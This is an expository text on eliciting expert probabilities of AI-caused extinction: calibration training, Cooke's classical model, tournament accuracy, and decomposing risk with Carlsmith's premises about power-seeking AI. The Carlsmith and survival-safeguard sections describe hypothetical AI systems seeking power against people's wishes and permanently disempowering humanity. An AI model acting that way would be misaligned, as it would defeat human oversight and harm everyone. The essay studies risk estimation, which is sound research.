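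## Training experts and testing their calibration

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at estimating probabilities, so elicitors often train a panel before asking the main questions, and test its members on questions whose answers the elicitor can look up. Training makes ordinary forecasts somewhat more accurate, but it is much less clear whether it helps with an event that has perhaps one chance in a thousand.

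### What calibration training consists of

The main exercise uses general-knowledge questions. A trainee might mark "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus" true or false and say how sure they are, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. After a few dozen questions, the trainer compares the trainee's stated confidence with the share of correct answers. The forum post *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a typical case, in which someone who feels 80% sure is right 65% of the time and learns to say 65% when they have that feeling. Psychologists call this comparison performance feedback, as opposed to outcome feedback, which only tells people the right answers.

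The statement about Mars comes from a commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested in Canada in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024). The course takes three to four hours and also teaches a check called the equivalent bet. Suppose you say you are 70% sure of an answer. You imagine choosing between two games. One pays $1,000 if your answer is right, and the other pays $1,000 if a wheel stops on a slice that covers 70% of it. If you would rather spin the wheel, you are less than 70% sure, so you lower the number and choose again until you have no preference. Trainees also do a premortem, in which they assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust it.

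The equivalent bet is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize. You can imagine betting on survival instead, but if the chance of survival is 99.9%, the losing slice of the wheel is only about a third of a degree wide. Few people could intuitively distinguish that from a slice a tenth as wide.

The Good Judgment Project, a team that included Philip Tetlock, taught a different mix of skills. The team outperformed four rivals in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its course took less than an hour, and the most important lesson was to start from a reference class. To forecast whether a government will fall this year, for example, you first look up how often similar governments have fallen, then consider what is special about this one. Trainees also learned to average several estimates, use simple statistical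 models, revise their forecasts as news came in, and watch for common biases.

### How much it helps

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgments each, with detailed feedback after every session. The trainees improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training.

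The best evidence on forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, because it assigned people to training at random and scored them on real events for about nine months. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that training improved accuracy by 6% to 12% in each of the four years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. On their scale, 0 is perfect and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and trained ones 0.38.

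In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick which lessons they had used for each forecast. Those who said they had used a reference class were much more accurate than average. This doesn't prove that the lesson caused the accuracy, since questions with an obvious reference class may be easier. But it is discouraging for anyone who wants to train a panel to forecast extinction, because extinction has no good reference class and the panel could make little use of the lesson with the best record.

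Results elsewhere are mixed. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks, and less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested two kinds of feedback and found that neither improved calibration.

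### Better judgment or just less confidence

A trainee who learns to judge their own knowledge should become less sure where they were overconfident and more sure where they were underconfident. Kelly and Mandel could test this because the 70 intelligence analysts they trained made both mistakes. When the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, the ranges were too narrow. When they answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was bigger, they were right more often than they expected. The course made their ranges much better but worsened their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't improve more on the other. The simplest explanation is that the course taught people to be less confident about everything, though there was no untrained comparison group.

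The Good Judgment Project's training may have worked partly in the same way. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly half a million forecasts from the project's first three years. Among people working alone, training cut overconfidence (average confidence minus the share of correct forecasts) from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0. Confidence fell by 1.4 points and accuracy rose by 0.8, so most of the gain came from lower confidence. Two or three years of forecasting experience did not improve calibration further.

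*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reported the same result from an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI system that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected, more certain probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. When the novices later worked without the AI, only the group that had seen the overcautious probabilities was better calibrated, with a calibration error about a third lower. Their judgements had become less extreme, but their ability to tell which cells showed signs of cancer had not clearly improved more than the other groups'.

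Training that makes experts less confident moves their probabilities towards 50%, which matters a great deal for tail outcomes. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance is 99.9% confident that it won't happen. If they learn to be less confident, their estimate of the risk goes up, whether or not it was too low.

The white-cell experiment gives a sense of how large the effect could be. Its statistical model corrects people's answers by multiplying their log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), by a factor. For the novices' answers before they saw the AI, the factor was about 0.29, which turns a stated 10% into roughly 35% and a stated 0.1% into roughly 12%. Half of the cells were cancerous, so there is no reason to apply this correction to extinction. But it shows how a habit that suits hard questions with mid-range probabilities can change a small probability more than a hundredfold.

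### From 10% to 0.1%

The evidence for the Good Judgment Project's training comes almost entirely from forecasts of events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. Moore and colleagues explain that the tournament's organisers tried to avoid events with a probability below 10% or above 90% because they regarded them as too easy.

About 8% of forecasts still expressed complete certainty, and only 84% of those came true, so outcomes that forecasters had ruled out happened about one time in six. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. The organisers had picked questions that were hard to call, so anyone who was certain was more likely to be wrong than on an ordinary question. These results therefore don't show that people's small probabilities are generally too small. The survey respondents who gave themselves a one-in-five chance of dying within a year, by contrast,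 overestimated a small probability.

There is better evidence that skilled forecasters can make fine distinctions. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 forecasts from the same project and rounded them to a few broad categories, like those intelligence agencies use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters' distinctions contained information. But the finest scale in the comparison was whole percentages, where 0.1% and 0.01% both round to zero, so the result doesn't show whether anyone can distinguish them.

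Forecasts of extremes can be poorly calibrated even when they are based on far more data than any expert on extinction has. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) shows that state-of-the-art statistical models are poorly calibrated for extreme wind speeds. Giving extremes more weight in training improved this but made the forecasts for common wind speeds less well calibrated. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) analyses the problem mathematically and gives examples of forecasts that pass the usual calibration tests but are still poorly calibrated for extremes. This research is about models, but there is no obvious reason why people would avoid the same problem.

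The trader and writer Nassim Taleb objects to using a record on yes-or-no questions at all. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he argues that such a record can mislead, or even point the wrong way, when a few huge events cause most of the harm. A forecaster might correctly predict how often epidemics break out but badly misjudge how many people the worst ones kill. This objection is weaker for a question about extinction itself, which is yes-or-no, than for using someone's record on small disasters to judge their views on enormous ones.

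Taleb also disputes the claim that people overestimate small probabilities, because uncertainty about a probability can justify a higher estimate. If you are 90% sure that a disaster has a probability of 1 in a million, but think there is a 10% chance that the true probability is 1 in 1,000, your overall estimate should be about 1 in 10,000. If a trainer told you to lower it to 1 in a million, your estimate would reflect your uncertainty less accurately.

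### About 3,000 questions without an event

The direct way to test small probabilities is to collect many events that forecasters think are very unlikely and count how many happen. Suppose we want to show that events someone calls nearly impossible happen less than once in 1,000 times. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance that none of n independent events happened would be 0.999ⁿ. To reject that rate with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

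0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the rate.

| True rate to rule out | Questions that must pass without an event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one event happens, the number of questions required for 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. The Good Judgment Project asked its forecasters 100 to 150 questions a year. At that pace, 3,000 questions would take 20 to 30 years, even if every question were about a very unlikely event.

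Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve this, because half a million forecasts about 344 events are still evidence about only 344 events. The events also have to be independent or nearly independent. Three thousand questions about whether particular banks will fail this year don't meet that condition, because there might be no failures in a good year and hundreds in a crisis.

Forecasters whose small probabilities are far too small are much easier to catch. If a forecaster says 0.1% for 300 events that each have a 1% chance, we would expect three of them to happen, and there is an 80% chance that at least two will. If 0.1% were right, the chance of two or more would be less than 4%. So a few hundred questions can usually expose a tenfold underestimate, though they can't show that 0.1% is correct. Elicitors can write that many questions about rare accidents, storms and bankruptcies, so the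 test is worth doing even though the results may not carry over to questions about extinction.

### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

Test results can also determine how much weight each expert gets. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Researchers have used it for volcanoes, nuclear safety and disease, among other subjects. It works like this:

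1. The elicitor mixes the questions of real interest with about ten seed questions. These ask for quantities in the same field whose values the elicitor knows, or will soon learn, and the experts don't.
2. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.
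3. The elicitor works out the shares s₁ to s₄ of the true values that fell in each interval and measures how far they are from the expected shares: D = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05).
4. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N seed questions, the elicitor gets it by comparing 2ND with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is an implausible excuse.
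5. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. If the plausible values run from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.
6. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the average information score. Anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight. The elicitor then scales the weights to add up to 100%.

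Here are three imaginary experts who have answered ten seed questions, with a cutoff of 0.05.

| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 62% |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 38% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so it seems right that C has no influence on the result. The difference between A and B is less convincing because it depends on one answer. If one of the two true values in B's lowest interval had fallen in the third interval instead, B's calibration score would also have been 0.83, and the weights would have been 38% for A and 62% for B.

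This sensitivity is one reason why people dispute the method. Early evaluations used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the weighted forecasts, which favours those forecasts. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, argued in 2008 for removing a seed question, setting the weights with the rest, and then predicting the one left out. When he did this for a set of past studies, weighting by performance had no clear advantage over weighting all experts equally. Cooke replied that this test is unfair to his method, because removing a question that an expert did badly on raises that expert's weight when predicting that same question.

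Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weights on 33 newer studies. They weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the seed questions, tested the weights on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with 32 when the weights were set and tested on the same questions. The advantage came from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones on the held-out questions.

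That trade is worrying for AI extinction because a falsely narrow range is more dangerous than a wide one. The seed questions are also a problem, because an expert who is good at predicting next year's investment in data centres or the best score on a benchmark may not know whether people could control a superintelligent system. The three values also give as little information about the far tail as LEAP's do, so an expert could get a perfect calibration score and still be wrong about extinction by a factor of a thousand.

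### What forecasters got wrong about AI by 2025

The XPT's short-run questions served much the same purpose as seed questions. In the research proposal *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock argued that long-run debates stall because nobody can reliably weigh conflicting claims. They wanted tournaments to keep holding people accountable for short-run accuracy while looking for ways to advance those debates. In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

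Forecasters had underestimated AI. This table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned in 2022 to the results that came about.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
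| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By the updating rule in the first section, these results should raise our confidence in the experts' view of AI progress relative to the superforecasters'. How much depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on the general pace of AI progress, and someone who misjudged that pace in 2022 would have missed all of them. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is nearer to 2.5 to 1. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) similarly argues that, without feedback along the way, even a perfectly consistent person should expect to be well calibrated only on events they consider independent. It concludes that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

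The Olympiad question also exaggerates the error somewhat. The question was in which year AI would win gold, so it could be scored by 2025 only if AI won early. Otherwise it would still be open. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates this effect by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knows every true probability. When the simulation checks the results before all the deadlines have passed, even this forecaster's probabilities look too low, because events that happen resolve immediately and the rest stay open until their deadlines.

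Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. The experts seem to have expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field.

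It also found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, so we can't use these results to decide which group to believe about extinction. They don't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant either, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which could hide a real relationship. The questions did distinguish the tournament's participants from members of the educated public, who did far worse than both groups.

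Underestimating AI's capabilities affects only part of an extinction estimate. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave very powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2100, and extinction a 1% chance if it did. Their overall estimate would be 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If recent progress convinced them that such AI was certain to arrive, the estimate would rise to 1%. To reach the experts' 3%, they would also have to change their mind about how dangerous it would be. Faster progress may be a reason to do so, since it leaves less time to prepare, but an AI system's mathematics score is weak evidence of whether people can control it.

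The results provide almost no information about the forecasters' calibration on tail outcomes. Even if all 38 questions had been about very unlikely events and none had happened, the results would only rule out true rates above about 7.6%. Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen.

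The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will, and experts gave 9%.

### Signs that training has not worked

Elicitors can check whether a calibration course has failed before asking experts about extinction. One way is to include both hard and easy questions in the final test, since people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If trainees' confidence has dropped on both, the course has probably just taught them to hedge. Trainees should also answer questions unlike those they practised on, because the training may not carry over to AI forecasts. For example, someone might become well calibrated on trivia but still be 95% sure of AI forecasts that come true 70% of the time.

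Researchers should count answers of 0% and 100% separately. If trained panellists still give these answers and some turn out wrong, the panellists are not ready to estimate the probability of a tail outcome. Researchers can also ask them about the rare accidents used to test response scales. If panellists give roughly the same answer for a 1-in-1,000 event and a 1-in-100,000 event, their 0.1% for extinction means little more than "very unlikely".

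The training may itself change the extinction estimates, and the only way to detect this is to train a random half of the panel. Suppose the untrained half has a median of 0.5% and the trained half 3%. If the trained half is also more accurate about rare accidents, that is some reason to prefer its extinction estimate. But if its estimates for the accidents are also six times too high, the course has merely raised all of its small probabilities.

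## Splitting the question into steps

When an outcome is too hard to judge directly, an elicitor can ask about smaller events and calculate the outcome's probability from the answers. Researchers call this decomposition. One form is a chain of conditions that must all hold, for example that someone builds a dangerous AI system and nobody stops it. Another is a list of alternative causes, such as an AI system acting on its own or a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

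The probabilities in a chain multiply:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

When a question is split into a chain of steps, experts have to estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. People find this difficult, and much of the argument about chains is over how badly they do it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain about AI comes from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, strategy or scientific research, that make plans, and that understand how having power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the forecasting project of the same name, later had superforecasters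 do the same. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the results. The running totals in this table multiply each step's probability by those of all the steps above it.

| By 2070, if the steps above hold | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters (median) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
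| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that would seek power against people's wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some of them do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
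| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative, because the product ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the steps, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

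In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Expecting faster AI progress can't fully explain the change, since making the first premise certain would by itself only raise the product to 7.9%. But a small increase in each of the six probabilities could. His original probabilities have the same product as six steps of 61% each, and six steps of 68% each give 10%.

### What the steps reveal about disagreements

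Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities, most of them using his premises. Their overall estimates had a median of about 3% and ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

The lowest estimate, from the philosopher David Thorstad, is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Yet Thorstad thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that such systems would become possible (75%). Almost all of the gap comes from two steps. Thorstad put the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build at 0.1%, and the chance that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power at 0.5%. Carlsmith put both at 40%. A reader who saw only the two totals might have guessed that they disagreed about how fast AI would advance.

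The table does the same for the superforecasters. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, and after four steps the totals are close, at 10% and 14%. So both gave roughly a one in ten chance that AI systems seeking power would do a trillion dollars of damage. They disagreed about whether people could then regain control, and about whether losing it for good would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers the last question largely ethical, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

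The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their medians. Some of that difference may come from multiplying medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 10% and 80%, another gives them 80% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' individual products are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%. An elicitor should therefore multiply each person's answers before combining results across people.

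Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a different definition. The superforecasters estimated a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, but the later deadline could account for much of the increase.

### Multiplying the wrong probabilities

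An example shows what happens when people forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world handles AI carelessly, and that each step towards disaster has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Someone who considers any step in isolation should therefore say 50%.

| Number of steps | Product of 50% for every step | Correct probability |
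|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26.6% |

The correct probability for three steps is the average over the two worlds, 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the same result if the respondent updates properly after each step. Once one step has gone wrong, the world is probably careless, so the probability rises to 82% for the next step and 89% for the one after that. With six steps, a respondent who instead gives 50% for every step gets an answer 17 times too low.

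Assuming that the earlier steps have happened can also make a later one less likely. Carlsmith thought that a serious accident might lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban, and so make a larger disaster less likely. An elicitor can't correct for dependence between steps with a standard adjustment, because the dependence may either raise or lower a later step's probability.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) lists four ways humanity could avoid destruction over the next few thousand years: science never produces extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, the AI's goals are harmless, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. Destruction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance of working, and rises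 to 66% if each has a 10% chance.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) replies that the safeguards depend on each other. The best way to detect dangerous AI may be to use other AI systems, which won't work if nobody can give AI harmless goals. If half the promising methods of detection rely on harmless AI, then detection has only a 25% chance of working once efforts to make AI harmless have failed, and the chance of destruction rises to 9.4%. Cappelen and colleagues had defined their 50% as the chance given that the earlier safeguards failed, so their formula is correct. Grossi's example is better read as a warning that someone who writes 50% for the last safeguard may not have thought about what those failures imply.

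### Whether long chains force low answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, argues that this way of estimating produces small numbers for almost anything. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each about 50%, and arrived at a 2% chance. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

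Yudkowsky blames three habits. People don't revise their picture of the world enough when they imagine the early stages happening, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid assigning probabilities near 0 or 100%. A sceptic can exploit the last habit by adding stages until the product of the probabilities is as small as they like.

One forecast is weak evidence for a general rule, especially when Yudkowsky picked that forecast after it had started to look bad. A forecaster who gives 2% to fifty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) Yudkowsky also attacked, replied that his probability for each stage did assume the earlier stages had succeeded. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. A reader pointed out that it is hard to take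 full account of that assumption. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance of a body being frozen and kept properly. If that happened, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, which would make the later stages more likely too.

Nate Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which multiplies out to about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had published versions with six and three steps, and his 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures. Soares's own estimates were 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and he thought even the higher figure was too low.

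Carlsmith answered that some claims really do require many things to be true. For example, nobody should object to multiplying the chances of winning the lottery, being struck by lightning and being eaten by a shark. He thought at least three claims about AI were separate: that powerful AI arrives by 2070, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail to make it safe. The difficulty of making AI safe, for instance, seems to have little to do with when it arrives.

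The reviews give both of them some support. Among people who used all six steps, answers ranged from 0.00002% to 65%, which we wouldn't expect if six steps forced people towards 1.6%. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the 65%, had assigned the steps probabilities that multiply to only 44%, and he too was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's three-step version came to about 5%, like the original, but he deliberately kept the two consistent, so it isn't independent evidence. To measure the bias, someone would have to randomly assign people to three steps or six.

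Soares also objected that Carlsmith had split disaster, rather than survival, into a chain of steps. Suppose avoiding disaster by 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. A person trying to be reasonable might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then 22.5%, which leaves 77.5% for disaster. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions fail, so the calculation depends on all three being necessary. A chain that ends in disaster likewise depends on each of its steps being necessary.

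### Adding up the routes to disaster

If survival requires several conditions to hold, the failure of any one of them is enough to cause ruin. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares lists more than a dozen things that have to go right, including enough time, technical success and good judgement inside the leading company. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

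Soares concedes that multiplying the chances of solving each problem would make survival look too unlikely, because a world competent enough to solve one problem would probably solve others. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the world is competent, and it has a 90% chance of solving each of ten problems if it is competent but only a 10% chance if it isn't, then each problem has an 18% chance of being solved overall. Multiplying those ten chances gives 1 in 28 million, but the correct probability of solving all ten is about 3.5%. Soares says that listing more problems can't lower the probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

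When the elicitor asks for the probability of each cause, the totals need a different correction. For two causes,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term removes futures that the sum has counted twice. It makes little difference when the probabilities are small. If loss of control has a 4% chance, an AI-assisted pandemic 3% and an AI-triggered nuclear war 2%, the sum is 9%, and assuming independence gives 8.7%. Ten independent causes with a 10% chance each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one happens is 65%, or only 10% if the ten always happen together instead of independently.

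Independence between disasters is a poor assumption, because a world that is bad at preventing one is probably bad at preventing others. It is easier to have respondents assign each future to one category, based on the cause without which most people would have survived. A future in which an AI system starts a nuclear war as part of taking control then counts only once. Because the categories don't overlap, their probabilities can be added.

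Even without double counting, slightly overestimating the probability of each cause in a long list can make an unlikely event look likely, as the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* observes. If ten causes each have a true probability of 0.1%, and a respondent never writes less than 1%, the total is at least 10% instead of 1%. Naming more causes may also make the event itself seem likelier, as support theory predicts. The post adds that people rarely do this sum openly, and tend instead to say that there are many routes to disaster and let the listener imagine a large total.

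### Missing branches

Engineers use a fault tree to organise the possible causes of a failure. It is a diagram with the failure at the top and branches for its causes. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how people use a fault tree for a car that won't start. People divided the cases of a car failing to start among branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus one for "all other problems".

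Some people got a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Judging by the answers to the full tree, "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47% to cover the missing branches, but it rose only to 14%. People assigned most of the missing probability to the branches still shown.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting one branch as two made it seem more important, which is known as partition dependence. Adding detail to a branch had little effect.

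Omissions are a bigger worry for AI than for cars, because mechanics know nearly everything that stops a car from starting, while nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could kill people. An "other" category is therefore necessary, but the experiment suggests that respondents will assign it too little probability. One way to check is to remove a named cause from the list shown to a random half of the panel. This group should give "other" a higher probability than the group with the full list does, by about the amount the full-list group gives the removed cause. If the difference is much smaller, "other" isn't capturing the probability of unlisted causes.

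A similar gap exists for ways to survive. Grossi adds a fifth safeguard to the four above, for everything nobody has thought of. At 50%, it halves the chance of destruction to 3.1%. If it actually represents four separate safeguards, each at 50%, the chance falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that no number or range for the total makes sense without an assumption about the unknown safeguards. This is a stronger objection to the 50% answers than to the method, since someone who knew something about each step would have no reason to answer 50% every time.

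### When splitting has improved estimates

Experiments on decomposition mostly concern quantities with a known answer. For example, someone who doesn't know how many haircuts Americans pay for each year can estimate the number by multiplying the population by the number of haircuts a typical person gets. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly assigned 151 people to answer problems either directly or in parts. Those who worked in parts made better judgements.

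In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting a question into steps had improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and very uncertain answers, but not for six others. They then asked 280 people to estimate the answers to ten new problems, and the 1,078 estimates followed the same pattern.

*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* explains that "extreme" in this research mostly means a very large number, such as a figure in the millions. The findings may therefore not apply to the probability of extinction, even though it is uncertain and many people think it is extreme. The method works for estimating haircuts because people know roughly how many Americans there are and how often they get a haircut themselves. They have no comparable knowledge of how often a trillion-dollar AI accident grows into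 a permanent loss of power. Splitting a question helps if the parts are easier than the whole, and some of Carlsmith's steps are nearly as hard as the original question.

The same work warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors that go in the same direction. If a respondent's six answers are each too high by a factor of 1.2, the product is three times too high. If each is off by that factor but in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. Someone who is generally optimistic or pessimistic about technology will tend to err in the same direction on every step and so make the larger error, though no individual answer will look strange.

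### The average and the typical result

Respondents usually give one number for each step in a chain, although they may be very unsure of it. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay for a prize competition, Alex Bates instead put wide distributions on the steps of a chain like Carlsmith's. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

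In a smaller example, each of six steps has a true probability of either 30% or 90%, equally likely and independent of the other steps. The average step is 60%, so the average product is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. But the typical combination has three low steps and three high ones, which gives a product of 2.0%.

| Number of steps at 90% | Share of combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 34% | 0.07% to 0.7% |
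| 3 | 31% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 23% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9% | 18% |
| 6 | 2% | 53% |

About two thirds of the combinations are less dangerous than the average, but a few are far more dangerous. The 11% with at least five high steps contribute over half of the average risk. Bates therefore calls averages misleading and argues that funders should spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world.

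That advice is sensible, but the typical value still isn't the probability of a catastrophe. Someone who can't tell which combination is true, and has to accept or refuse a bet today, should use 4.7%. Betting at 2% would lose money on average. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should also use 4.7%, because the rare dangerous combinations account for most of the expected deaths.

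Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives less weight to high values than an ordinary average. In the comments on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked whether anything justifies using this method across possible worlds. Another thought it a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people. Those tasks are different, so a method that suits disagreement between forecasters, which a later section covers, may be wrong for one person's uncertainty about which world is real.

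Readers also objected that Bates varied the numbers for each step but kept the same steps throughout. If the steps omit a route to disaster, even very wide distributions for each step won't account for it.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was minuscule. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that the chance of a mistake in such an argument may be far larger than the probability the argument arrives at. The overall probability of a disaster X is

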